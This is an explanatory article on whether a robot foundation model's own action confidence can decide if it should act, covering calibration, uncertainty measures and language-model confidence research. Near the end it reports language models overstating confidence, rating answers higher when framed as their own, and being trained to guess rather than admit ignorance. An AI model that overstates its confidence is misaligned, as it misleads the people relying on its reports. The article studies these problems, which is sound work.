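# Policy confidence as a test of whether a robot foundation model should act

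## How robot foundation models act, and what it means to gate them

Robot foundation models are large neural networks that control robots across many tasks, usually by turning camera images and a written or spoken instruction into movement. Engineers often start with a model that already handles images and text and train it further on recordings of robots at work. The resulting vision-language-action (VLA) model serves as the robot's policy, which maps what the robot observes to its next action. Many policies also yield a number that can be read as confidence in that action, such as the probability of the chosen movement or the agreement among several sampled movements. An engineer could use this policy confidence to decide whether the robot should act at all, if it proves reliable enough.

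Checking confidence before acting matters more for a robot than for a chatbot. A person can usually read a wrong sentence and discard it before it has any consequences, but a wrong movement takes effect as the arm moves, and a later command can't repair a broken bottle. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, give the example of a robot handling a valuable, fragile object, which could pass the task to a human before an accident if it accurately estimated its chance of success. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, are more concerned with the people nearby, because a robot may hand them something before they are ready or touch them when they had reason to expect it to stay still. Many robot errors are harmless, such as dropping a towel the robot can pick up again, and a wrong sentence can do lasting damage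 once somebody relies on it, but a check on a physical action is of little use unless it comes before the movement.

### From an instruction to a movement

"Put the wine bottle on the rack" is an instruction from LIBERO (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), a simulation benchmark with 130 manipulation tasks in four suites. Each task has a written instruction, 50 demonstrations by human operators and a goal condition that the simulator checks. The wine bottle task is in the LIBERO-Goal suite, whose ten tasks share objects and layout and differ only in what the robot should do with the objects.

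At the start of a rollout (one complete attempt at the task), the policy receives a camera image and a text instruction. *OpenVLA* (2024) describes an open-source model in which a vision encoder converts the image into numerical features, and a small projection layer converts those features into a form that a language model accepts. The language model (Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters) processes them together with the instruction and outputs seven action tokens instead of ordinary text: three shift the gripper through space, three rotate it, and one opens or closes it. Each token stands for one of 256 bins, which evenly divide the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the movements in the training data. *Are Foundation Models the Route to Full-Stack Transfer in Robotics?* (2026), an overview of the field, repeats the comparison that this is "like controlling your arm by verbally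 saying which muscles should contract". The robot makes the small movement, the camera supplies a new image, and the loop repeats about six times a second on a consumer graphics card.

To pick each token, OpenVLA computes a probability for every entry on a fixed list, so measuring policy confidence takes almost no extra computation. Zollo and Zemel, for instance, average the probabilities of the seven chosen tokens.

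Other models do without the list. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *$\pi_0$*, introduced a VLA model that outputs continuous values and looks further ahead. Its inputs are two or three camera images, the instruction and the robot's joint angles, and its output is an action chunk, a sequence of 50 future actions that arrives in one go. The model produces the chunk by flow matching. It starts from 50 actions' worth of random noise and refines them in ten steps, each of which applies

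$$\mathbf{A}^{\tau+\delta} = \mathbf{A}^{\tau} + \delta\,\mathbf{v}(\mathbf{A}^{\tau}, \mathbf{o}),$$

where $\mathbf{A}^{\tau}$ is the partly refined chunk, $\mathbf{o}$ is the observation (images, instruction and joint angles), $\mathbf{v}$ is the direction of correction that the network has learned, and the step size $\delta$ is 0.1. After ten steps the noise has become a smooth reach toward the bottle. This procedure attaches no ready-made probability to the finished chunk. An engineer who wants policy confidence from such a model has to construct it, for example by starting from several different draws of noise and measuring how far the resulting chunks agree.

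Chunks also affect how often a gate can intervene. Black and colleagues' robots execute only part of each 50-action chunk before computing a new one. Robots that run at 20 actions a second execute 16 actions, which takes 0.8 seconds, and those that run at 50 actions a second execute 25, which takes half a second. During that time, the robot follows the plan without using new images. If a gate checks only newly computed chunks, the robot can move for up to 0.8 seconds before the next check, which is long enough to knock over a bottle.

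*Rho* (2026) still uses flow matching with action chunks, partly because predicting chunks can reduce the build-up of small errors. The two families also overlap. The model in *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (2025) moves the robot with flow-matched chunks at 50 actions a second, but it is also trained to predict the same chunks as discrete tokens.

### Learning by copying demonstrations

Most of this ability comes from behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to reproduce the actions in recorded demonstrations. A human operator steers the arm to the bottle, grasps it and places it on the rack, while the system records every observation $o_t$ and the operator's action $a_t$. Training adjusts the policy $\pi$ to reduce the average of a loss $\mathcal{L}(\pi(o_{\le t}; T), a_t)$ over all recorded steps, where $T$ is the task and the loss grows as the policy's output departs from the operator's action. OpenVLA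 uses the same loss that language models use to predict the next word, applied to action tokens from 970,000 demonstrations. For $\pi_0$, the loss is the squared error in the direction of correction.

Neither loss includes the outcome of a rollout. Both train the policy to match the operator at each step, so the probability it assigns to an action reflects how likely the operator would be to take that action, rather than how likely the task is to succeed. Behaviour cloning is no longer the only training method, and the $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$ model also learns from the robot's own experience.

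As Jang, Choi and colleagues point out, behaviour cloning pairs every training input with a demonstrated action. Each demonstration begins with an instruction and ends when the task is complete, and some data pipelines even delete the moments when the arm is still. The data therefore contain no examples in which the robot should not act. A policy trained this way outputs an action chunk for any input, including an empty string after speech recognition fails, a stray sentence from a conversation across the room, or a request for a bottle that is not on the table. The ability to refrain has to come from additional training or from something outside the policy.

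### Choosing how to act, and deciding whether to

Researchers already use policy confidence, though mostly to choose among candidate motions. *Verifier-free Test-Time Sampling for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes MG-Select, a method that samples several actions for the same observation, scores each one, and carries out the one with the highest score. Raw likelihood was generally a weak score. A model fine-tuned on a task often memorises the demonstrated paths, so its probabilities concentrate on a few actions and the samples are nearly identical. MG-Select instead runs the same model a second time with the instruction, the joint readings or both masked, and scores each candidate by how far its token probabilities diverge from the masked version.

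The relative gains are larger where data are scarce. On pick-and-place tasks in a simulated kitchen, with 30 demonstrations per task, MG-Select raised the success rate from 5.3% to 7.2%, and to 14.2% when the researchers also trained the model on masked inputs. With 300 demonstrations per task, the rate rose from 43.2% to 46.9%. *VeriSpace* (2026) has the same aim but uses a separately trained verifier, which scores candidates for spatial accuracy and progress toward the goal.

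These results are good evidence that a model's own probabilities contain useful information. They do not show whether the robot should have acted, because a selector always returns an action. In the experiment that reached a 14.2% success rate, the robot acted in every attempt, including those that failed.

Let $M(o,a)$ be the score of action $a$ under observation $o$. A selector picks the $a$ with the largest $M(o,a)$, while a gate lets $a$ proceed only if $M(o,a)$ reaches some threshold $\tau$. Adding a quantity $b(o)$ that depends only on the scene leaves the selector's choices unchanged, since every candidate in a given scene gains the same amount, but it may change all of the gate's decisions. For example, a score that runs high in cluttered scenes could still identify the best grasp in the clutter while passing every bad grasp there too. Conversely, a score that depends only on the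 scene is useless for choosing between two grasps, but it could be an excellent gate if it fell whenever the robot was about to fail. Success at selection is therefore weak evidence for success at gating, which requires scores that are comparable across scenes, tasks and moments.

### Gates and fallbacks

A gate is a rule that decides whether the robot carries out a proposed action. When the gate withholds an action, the robot performs a fallback, such as holding still or retreating. Jang, Choi and colleagues built a gate that requests two action chunks before the first movement, both from the same observation and random seed, one with the given instruction and one with an empty string. If the distance between the chunks exceeds a threshold, which the researchers set from the policy's own sampling noise, the rollout proceeds. Otherwise, the instruction has made almost no difference to the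 motion, and the arm stays still with its gripper open for the whole episode. MG-Select also compares the model's output with full inputs to its output with some inputs missing, but it takes a maximum instead of applying a threshold.

The right fallback depends on when the gate intervenes. Opening the gripper and holding the arm still is sensible before the robot has touched anything, but doing so halfway to the rack would drop the bottle. Retreating can also be hazardous if the bottle is wedged against something. Even when a gate correctly intervenes, a poor fallback can cause harm.

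In practice there are three possible decisions:

- **Act:** carry out the proposed action.
- **Ask:** put a question to a person, or hand the decision or the task to a person or another system, which is called deferral.
- **Hold:** withhold the action and use the fallback.

If there are two wine bottles on the table, the robot should obviously ask which one is meant. If there is no bottle, or nobody to answer, it should hold off. Published systems give the robot different sets of options. Zollo and Zemel describe a 2026 system by Yuan and co-workers whose verifier chooses between executing an action, asking a clarifying question and requesting help with the movement. In *VLAConf* (2026), by Huang, Gu and colleagues, the robot either continues or requests assistance.

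The decision whether to act can come before the first movement or at any point during the rollout. Zollo and Zemel illustrate the later option using OpenVLA and the wine bottle, with a rule that halts the robot when the gripper is touching or about to touch an object and confidence is in the lowest tenth of values for that stage of the task. In one simulated rollout, confidence dropped sharply between 20% and 40% of the way through, and the robot then knocked the bottle down and could not recover. A halt at the 40% mark would have come before contact. In another rollout, confidence also began below the threshold but then rose, and the robot succeeded. A gate at the first step would have stopped both. The rule made mistakes in other cases, including one where confidence was low during the grasp but the rollout ended well. Zollo and Zemel offer the rule as a proof of concept rather than a tested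 safeguard.

The usual success rate, which counts how often the robot completes the instructed task, is not enough to judge a gate. If the bottle does not end up on the rack, the result counts as the same failure whether the robot held still, tried and failed, or turned on the stove instead. Jang, Choi and colleagues therefore record separately whether the robot starts to move and which task it completes.

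### Measuring a confidence score

Suppose each rollout $i$ has a confidence $c_i$ between 0 and 1 and an outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Two properties of the confidence score matter for a gate, and they are easy to confuse.

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and observed frequency. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard illustration: of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. Formally, $P(Y=1 \mid C=c)=c$ for every value of $c$. No finite experiment can check every value, so researchers sort the cases into bins of similar confidence and compute the expected calibration error,

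$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|,$$

where $|B_m|$ is the number of cases in bin $m$, $n$ is the total, and the two terms inside the bars are the bin's success rate and its average confidence. Zero is perfect.

Discrimination is how well the score ranks failures as riskier than successes. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that the score marks a randomly chosen failed rollout as riskier than a randomly chosen successful one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The Brier score, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (c_i - y_i)^2$, reflects both calibration and discrimination. It is the average squared difference between confidence $c_i$ and outcome $y_i$, so lower is better.

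Suppose a robot succeeds in 90 of 100 rollouts and assigns 90% confidence to every one. It is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero. Its Brier score is $0.9 \times 0.1^2 + 0.1 \times 0.9^2 = 0.09$, which looks good. But its AUROC is 0.5 because the confidence is the same for failures and successes, so any threshold either lets all 100 rollouts through or stops them all.

The same robot could instead be given confidence scores of 0.6 on every rollout that succeeds and 0.5 on every rollout that fails. The ECE would then be a very poor 0.41 and the Brier score would worsen to 0.169, but the AUROC would be 1, and a threshold of 0.55 would stop all ten failures and none of the successes. Anyone with a record of past outcomes could also fix the calibration by relabelling the two values, whereas relabelling a constant score cannot produce a ranking.

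Huang and colleagues tested a similar constant score on a $\pi_{0.5}$ policy that succeeded in about 91% of LIBERO rollouts. As a baseline, they assigned every rollout the success rate from an earlier set of attempts. This baseline had an ECE of 0.017, the lowest of the four methods compared, and a Brier score of 0.094, almost exactly the figure in the invented example. Its AUROC for failures was 0.5. A score can therefore have a low ECE on a policy that usually succeeds and still provide no information about which attempts will fail.

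## What an action probability measures

A gate has to determine whether an action is a good idea, and a policy's action probabilities don't necessarily measure that. Suppose the robot is about to close its gripper on the wine bottle. The *action likelihood* is the probability that a human demonstrator in the same situation would have chosen that movement. The *success probability* is the chance that the bottle ends up on the rack if the robot makes the movement and then continues under its own policy. *Acceptability* is whether the robot may make the movement, given who is nearby, what might break and what the user asked for.

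An action can easily be likely under the policy and likely to complete the task, yet still be unacceptable. Suppose a robot is placing a bottle on a rack where someone is resting a hand. The demonstrators always carried the bottle straight to the rack, so the action likelihood is high, and the arm might complete the task 95% of the time, but the movement is unacceptable because the arm could hit the person's hand. A benchmark that checks only where the bottle ends up would still record a success. Zollo and Zemel warn that a well-calibrated policy may produce actions that violate physical safety constraints.

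Success probability also depends on what the robot does after the movement in question. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues, 2026) shows that the best possible prediction of success partway through a rollout is the policy's value function. In reinforcement learning, this is the expected future reward, which here is 1 for a completed task and 0 for a failed one. The value function accounts for all of the robot's later actions, including mistakes that no demonstrator would have made.

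### What behaviour cloning fits

Behaviour cloning, as its loss functions already suggested, fits only the action likelihood. Write $q(a \mid o)$ for the action likelihood under observation $o$ and $\pi(a \mid o)$ for the policy's probability. OpenVLA's training loss is the cross-entropy on the demonstrated action tokens, and its average over the demonstrators' choices is

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim q}\bigl[-\log \pi(a \mid o)\bigr] = H(q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, \pi).$$

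The entropy $H(q)$ measures how varied the demonstrators' choices are and does not depend on the model. The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's probabilities are from the demonstrators', and it is zero only when $\pi = q$. Training therefore pushes the policy's probabilities toward the action likelihood, and no term in the formula represents success or acceptability. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2026) explains that flow-matching policies use a different loss but also learn to match the distribution of the demonstrations.

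A policy that imitates mostly successful demonstrations can be expected to act competently, but its action probabilities are not forecasts of success. If the data contain only successes, an action may be rare because it never works or because operators had no reason to prefer it, and the policy gives it a low probability in both cases. *OpenVLA* reports a similar result for DROID, a varied collection of robot recordings added to the training data. The model's accuracy in predicting DROID's action tokens stayed low throughout training, and the paper suggests that fitting such diverse data might take a larger model or a larger share of the training mix. If that is right, the low accuracy had little to do with the quality of the demonstrations.

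Godwin (2026), in *CalVLA*, tested the effect of including outcomes in training. Godwin started with OpenVLA and paired observations from successful and failed rollouts of the same task, taken at about the same fraction of the way through. A new loss penalised the model unless its average token confidence was at least 0.2 higher on the observation from the successful rollout. On 100 held-out starting configurations, the confidence of the least certain token had an AUROC of 0.4485 before this training, slightly worse than guessing, and 0.7327 after it. The share of successful rollouts fell from 58% to 55%, and because the retrained policy moves differently, the two AUROC figures come from somewhat different rollouts. In this experiment, which covers one model on one simulated benchmark, the probabilities were uninformative about failure after imitation alone and became informative after training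 on outcomes.

### The case for a link

There is still a decent argument that a higher action probability should mean a higher chance of success. Zollo and Zemel point out that a policy is more likely to succeed in familiar states, where it also tends to assign high probability to the actions it selects. If hundreds of demonstrations show a gripper approaching a bottle in much the same way, the policy assigns high probability to that approach, and copying it usually works. A low probability may mean that the instruction is ambiguous, that the scene differs from the training data or that the camera image is hard to interpret, and each of these makes failure more likely. Zollo and Zemel treat the link between probability and success as a hypothesis to test, because training does not guarantee it.

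Francis-Meretzki and colleagues trained a predictor of success on rollouts labelled as successes or failures, using only the sequence of action probabilities as input. Its estimates were competitive with those of predictors that used the model's internal features. The probabilities therefore contain usable information about success, although the predictor needed outcome labels to extract it.

A policy's confidence predicts success only where familiarity produces both a concentrated probability and a good result. Suppose the robot can grasp a bottle equally well from the left or the right, and the demonstrators did each half the time. A perfect imitator gives each approach a probability of 0.5. If both succeed 98% of the time, the policy's confidence is 48 percentage points below its success rate. With ten equally good approaches, each demonstrated equally often, its confidence would fall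 to 0.1, but the robot would succeed just as often. Real policies learn such splits. In a task where the robot pushes a T-shaped block into a target area, the policy in *Diffusion Policy* (2023) approached the contact point from the left and the right about equally often.

A policy can have low confidence in an action that does not affect the outcome. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues construct a two-step problem in which the first action earns the reward and the second makes no difference. An optimal demonstrator picks the second action at random, so a policy that copies the demonstrator perfectly has a confidence of 0.5 even though success is already certain. Their practical example is a robot arm moving without holding anything. If the demonstrators opened and closed the empty gripper at random, the policy will have low confidence in its gripper actions, which do not affect the task.

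High confidence can be equally misleading. Suppose the bottle stood on the left of the table in every demonstration, and somebody has now swapped it with a jar on the right. A policy that has memorised the motion may reach left with a probability of 0.98 on every token and pick up the jar instead of the bottle. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Lee and Har, 2026) cites recent studies in which VLA models failed overconfidently in changed conditions, sometimes ignoring the instruction and repeating memorised movements.

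In the swapped scene, 0.98 is wrong even as the probability of a demonstrator's action, since a demonstrator would have reached right. The loss constrains the policy only on inputs like those in the training data, and this scene was unlike them. A policy that imitates accurately can also fail confidently. If the bottle is wet, a demonstrator might make exactly the movement the policy predicts, and the bottle would still slip. Confidence can even stay high after the bottle has broken, because the policy may still assign a high probability to one next movement.

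A gate with a threshold of 0.8 would block both good grasps but let the robot pick up the jar. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would allow the good grasps as well as picking up the jar. If an engineer instead treated 0.5 as safe and 0.98 as dangerous, the gate would block every ordinary reach in which the policy was confident and correct.

### From seven probabilities to one

A token-based policy produces several probabilities for each movement, and somebody has to decide how to combine them. OpenVLA generates its seven tokens in order, so the probability of token $k$ is conditional on the observation and on the tokens before it:

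$$p_k = \pi(w_k \mid o, w_1, \ldots, w_{k-1}).$$

The product $p_1 p_2 \cdots p_7$ is, by the chain rule, the policy's probability for the whole movement. Suppose the six tokens that shift and rotate the gripper each have a probability of 0.99, and the token that opens or closes it has a probability of 0.40. The product is about 0.38, the minimum is 0.40, the geometric mean (the seventh root of the product) is about 0.87, and the arithmetic mean is about 0.91. A gate with a threshold of 0.8 would allow the movement if it used either mean as its score, but block it if it used the product or the minimum.

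Which answer is better depends on what the gripper is doing, which none of the formulas takes into account. If the gripper is empty and far from any object, the uncertain token is probably harmless and the means give the better answer. If its fingers are around the neck of the bottle, that token may determine whether the bottle falls.

The product has the clearest meaning as an action likelihood, but it shrinks as the number of tokens grows. A chunk of 50 seven-token actions has 350 tokens, so if each token has a probability of 0.99, the product is about 0.03. Averages avoid this problem. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) uses the mean and the maximum of $-\log p_k$ as uncertainty scores, which rank movements exactly as the geometric mean and the minimum do. It also uses entropy, which depends on how the probability is spread over all the tokens the policy could have chosen.

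Zollo and Zemel compared four rules on OpenVLA and three other token-based models, using confidence before the first movement. Averaged over the models, the arithmetic mean had the lowest ECE, at 0.137, followed by the geometric mean at 0.145, the maximum at 0.148 and the minimum at 0.270. The ranking varied by model. The minimum was best for MolmoAct, and the maximum was best for UniVLA, with an ECE of 0.049.

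With seven tokens, at least one is nearly always close to certain, so the maximum token probability stays near 1. OpenVLA failed in about 25% of the rollouts, and the maximum had an ECE of 0.251 on them, almost exactly what a constant confidence of 1 would produce. The maximum's good result on UniVLA is less impressive than it looks, because UniVLA failed in only about 4% of its rollouts and any score near 1 would have had a low ECE there.

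The models' tokens also differ in kind, so a confidence of 0.7 need not mean the same thing in UniVLA and OpenVLA. UniVLA describes a movement with four tokens, each from a list of 16, and a separate decoder turns them into motion. Random guessing would give each of its tokens a probability of about 0.06, compared with 0.004 for one of OpenVLA's 256 bins.

The top probability can also understate a policy's confidence in a movement, because neighbouring bins stand for nearly identical movements. A policy that divides its probability equally among three adjacent bins has a top probability of only 0.33. *Enhancing Linguistic Generalization of VLA* (2026) describes a related effect on accuracy. After additional training on reworded instructions, OpenVLA's exact-token accuracy fell slightly, but its predictions came within five bins of the demonstrated one considerably more often, so the arm would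 more often move almost as demonstrated.

Some newer models predict all their tokens in a single pass to save time. *Physical AI* (2026) notes that these models no longer represent the joint distribution over tokens explicitly. Suppose a left approach requires the wrist to turn left and a right approach requires it to turn right. A model that generates tokens in order can give each matching pair a probability of 0.5. If a model predicts the two tokens separately, each direction has a probability of 0.5 for both the approach and the wrist. Multiplying these gives each matching pair a probability of 0.25, the same as a left approach with the wrist turned right.

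Scoring a whole rollout also requires a rule for combining values across time steps. In *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) averaged OpenVLA's token entropy over every token and step on ten long LIBERO tasks. The AUROC for failure was 0.51 on one half of the rollouts and 0.47 on the other, no better than guessing. They argue that entropy in a failed rollout may stay low except for a brief spike near the mistake, which averaging dilutes. Taking the largest value instead did even worse, because successful rollouts also contain short, harmless spikes while the robot handles objects.

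### Policies without token probabilities

Flow-matching policies output continuous movements, so the natural counterpart of a token probability is a probability density. A density over positions is measured per unit of length, so its value depends on the unit. If the policy's distribution over one coordinate of the gripper's target is a bell curve with a standard deviation of one millimetre, its peak density is about 0.4 per millimetre, or 400 per metre. The probability of landing within half a millimetre of the peak is 38% in either unit, but the density itself is not a probability. For a chunk of 50 actions with three position coordinates each, switching from millimetres to metres multiplies the joint density by $10^{450}$.

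The change multiplies every density by the same factor, so the ranking of actions stays the same. An engineer who kept to one robot and one set of units could still choose a threshold from past data, but a density of 0.9 doesn't count as high across all robots and units. Token probabilities have a milder version of this weakness, which is easy to miss because the number of bins is fixed. If the bell curve is centred on a bin and its standard deviation equals the bin's width, the top bin has a probability of 0.38. With bins half as wide, the same curve would give the top bin a probability of about 0.20.

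Densities also take a lot of computation. To compute one for a flow-matching model, an engineer has to track how the learned correction stretches or compresses the space around each sample, which Römer and colleagues say requires a prohibitive amount of computation in high dimensions. *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots* (2025) avoids this for diffusion-based models by using token probabilities from a discrete representation that the model computes before the diffusion stage. These probabilities are on a familiar scale, but they describe an intermediate step, and the final motion may differ.

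Policies with regression heads output a single movement and no distribution. Many minimise the absolute error, and *Physical AI* points out that the best output under that loss is the median of each coordinate. If half the demonstrators reached five centimetres to the left of the bottle and half reached five centimetres to the right, every point in between has the same expected error, including a reach straight into the bottle. Because the policy outputs a single movement either way, its output doesn't show whether the demonstrators agreed.

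For flow-matching policies, the usual substitute for an action probability is the spread of several sampled action chunks. Lee and Har measured it with five samples per step from $\pi_{0.5}$, a successor to $\pi_0$, in versions of LIBERO with objects in new positions. They scored how well spread distinguished failures from successes by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance. It reached 0.943 in the suite that tests spatial relationships but 0.484 in the suite that tests different objects. Römer and colleagues compared a related measure, the entropy of the sampled chunks, with success rates across ten long tasks. Tasks with higher entropy had lower success rates for two policies, though the rank correlations were only 0.31 and 0.14, and somewhat higher success rates for a third.

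### Inherent uncertainty and missing knowledge

Sample spread is unreliable partly because it has two causes. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the task, as when there are several valid ways to grasp a bottle, and it remains even with more training data. Epistemic uncertainty comes from having too few relevant demonstrations, so adding more reduces it. Rao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty*, illustrate both with $\pi_{0.5}$ and a mug. While the arm approached the mug, the sampled chunks formed a tight cluster. At the start of the grasp they split into groups, because the policy could close the gripper now or slightly later. After unexpected collisions, which the training data did not cover, they scattered widely. A gate that measured only the spread could react to the ordinary grasp as well as to the collision.

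Lee and Har give the standard decomposition. If $\theta$ stands for the parameters of a model that fits the training data $\mathcal{D}$, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(a \mid o, \mathcal{D}) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(a \mid o, \theta)\bigr] + \mathrm{Var}_{\theta}\bigl[\mathbb{E}(a \mid o, \theta)\bigr].$$

The first term is the average spread within a model, which represents inherent uncertainty. The second is the disagreement between different models' average predictions, which represents missing knowledge. Suppose two models both reach five centimetres left or right with equal probability. Each has a variance of 25 square centimetres and an average of zero, so the first term is 25 and the second is zero. If instead one model always reaches five centimetres left and the other always reaches five centimetres right, the first term is zero and the second is 25. The total is the same, but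 an engineer with only one of these models would see no spread in its samples, even though the data don't determine which way to reach.

The spread of a single policy's samples can nevertheless correlate with a lack of training data for a while. In *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026) began with a policy that had no demonstrations for seven of ten tasks. Its samples spread more widely on those tasks, and the rank correlation between spread and lack of demonstrations was 0.64. After ten rounds of additional training, when every task had some demonstrations, that correlation had dropped to 0.21. The disagreement between two separately trained policies still had a correlation of 0.82 with lack of demonstrations. Keller and colleagues conclude that the earlier correlation for the single policy was indirect, since its spread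 contains no term for what the policy has not learned.

Using several policies does not always solve the problem, because they may disagree for harmless reasons. *Diff-DAgger* (2024) shows that the variance of actions across a group of policies is also high in familiar states with more than one valid action, because the policies choose different ones. Römer and colleagues reduce this problem by comparing the corrections that two policies apply to the same partly refined chunk. In theory, two policies with the same left-or-right distribution would then show no disagreement.

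Even a perfect measure of missing knowledge would differ from the probability of success. Keller and colleagues changed the camera images, instructions and scenes that their policy received, and measured how well an unfamiliarity score detected each change. The changes that the score detected better generally reduced success more. But among the changes it detected almost perfectly, some reduced success by less than 20 percentage points and others caused complete failure. Inherent uncertainty can matter just as much when it is about the result of a movement rather than which movement to choose. A robot trained on unlimited demonstrations might still drop a wet glass bottle three times in ten, and a gate that blocked actions only in unfamiliar situations would allow the attempt.

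## Miscalibration in other generative models, and how far it carries over

Researchers have studied the confidence of image classifiers and language models for much longer than that of robot models. VLA models share much of their design and training with language models, so some of the findings may carry over. But a robot's movement, unlike an answer to a question, is only one step in a longer task.

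### From image classifiers to language models

Guo and colleagues (2017) found that modern image classifiers were overconfident, meaning that their confidence exceeded their accuracy. Minderer and colleagues (2021) later found that newer, more accurate classifiers were better calibrated, so accurate classifiers need not be overconfident. Ovadia and colleagues (2019) found that calibration gets worse under distribution shift, when the conditions of use differ from those of training, as they do for a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen.

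Guo and colleagues' remedy, temperature scaling, is still common. It divides a network's raw scores $z$ by a constant $T$ before converting them into probabilities, $\mathrm{softmax}(z/T)$. An engineer chooses $T$ using cases with known outcomes. A value above 1 evens out the probabilities without changing which option is most likely, but it can change how cases rank against each other. Suppose a policy gives its top bin a probability of 0.60 in one scene and spreads the rest evenly over eight other bins, while in another scene it splits its probability 0.55 to 0.45 between two bins. With $T = 2$, the top probabilities become 0.30 and 0.53, so a gate would now rank the second scene above the first.

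Language models start out better calibrated. OpenAI's GPT-4 report (2023) found that the model was well calibrated after pre-training, when it had only learned to predict text, and less so after post-training, which turns it into an assistant. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) found that language models could also estimate fairly well whether their own answers were right, given a suitable prompt. Pre-training produces good calibration because, when the answer to a question is a single letter, the probability of the next token is also the probability of that answer, and cross-entropy training pushes it toward how often the letter follows such a question.

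*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) measures how post-training affects calibration in six open models, using multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. It uses the probabilities of the four answer letters as the model's confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) rose after post-training in all six models, from 0.057 to 0.109 in Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.062 to 0.421 in Gemma 3 4B, even though accuracy improved. Most of the increase remained without the chat format, so the training itself was the main cause.

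The same models were also more confident in an answer when the prompt presented it as their own than when it presented the same answer as the user's. The difference averaged 16 percentage points when confidence was measured as the probability of the word "true", and 27 points when the model picked a phrase such as "very high". This is a reason for caution about any system in which a model grades its own output.

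It is less clear which part of post-training harms calibration. This matters for robots because most VLA policies learn by imitation and only some go through reinforcement learning. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites work by Xie and co-workers, who found that fitting example answers tends to produce calibrated confidence and that optimising a reward produces overconfidence. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) also links reinforcement learning to poor calibration. Training language models this way on problems with checkable answers concentrated their probabilities on fewer tokens, and calibration was worse where the concentration was stronger. However, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which Zhu and co-workers attribute miscalibration mainly to instruction tuning and synthetic data. Instruction tuning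 is often a form of imitation, so a policy trained only by imitation may also be miscalibrated.

### Where current models stand

Companies often hide their models' token probabilities, so researchers prompt the models for confidence estimates instead. Xiong and colleagues (2024) found that these estimates were often too high, although calibration tended to improve as models became more capable.

Measurements from 2026 vary a great deal between models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, some of them practically unanswerable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence would give a Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer, but five of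 the 15 models did worse than random guessing.

Among newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol still shows a large gap between confidence and accuracy. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), it gave nearly all its answers a confidence of at least 90%. Those answers averaged about 98% confidence, but about 82% were right. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on clean material and mildly overconfident when the relevant evidence was buried. On Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, the first models tested had calibration errors above 80%, and the lowest on the leaderboard is now 20%. The organisers admitted only questions that several leading models had answered incorrectly, so overconfidence looks worse there than it would on ordinary questions.

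A badly calibrated score can still rank cases usefully. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open problems in geometric analysis that it rated itself at least 50% likely to solve. On the 87 problems that remained after an audit, its average forecast was 62%, but it solved only 10%. Its forecasts still had an AUROC of 0.714, so a solved problem usually had a higher forecast than an unsolved one. The model solved four of the 17 problems with forecasts of at least 75%, compared with five of the other 70. That difference helps a mathematician decide which problems to use computing time on. The same threshold would work very badly as a gate on whether to act, because 13 of the 17 attempts it allowed would have failed.

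In other cases, confidence doesn't even rank correct answers above wrong ones. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* tested whether models' stated confidence tracked correctness when they had to identify a teenager's answer. In five of the six models, confidence was either unrelated to correctness or tended to be higher when the model was wrong.

Calibration errors at high confidence matter most for a gate, because those are the cases the gate lets through, and an average across all confidence levels can hide them. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports average calibration errors of 0.12 to 0.13 for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 on a proof task. At the highest confidence level, however, the error was 0.008 for GPT-5.2, 0.05 for Claude and 0.12 for Gemini.

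### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues (2025) argue that training rewards a model for guessing over admitting that it does not know. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that benchmarks AI models, makes a similar point about tests that do not penalise wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong one costs $\lambda$ points and a refusal earns nothing. A model with probability $p$ of being right then gains $p - \lambda(1-p)$ on average by answering, which is better than refusing only if

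$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda = 0$, even a wild guess is better than refusing, whereas with $\lambda = 1$, the model should answer only if it is more likely to be right than wrong.

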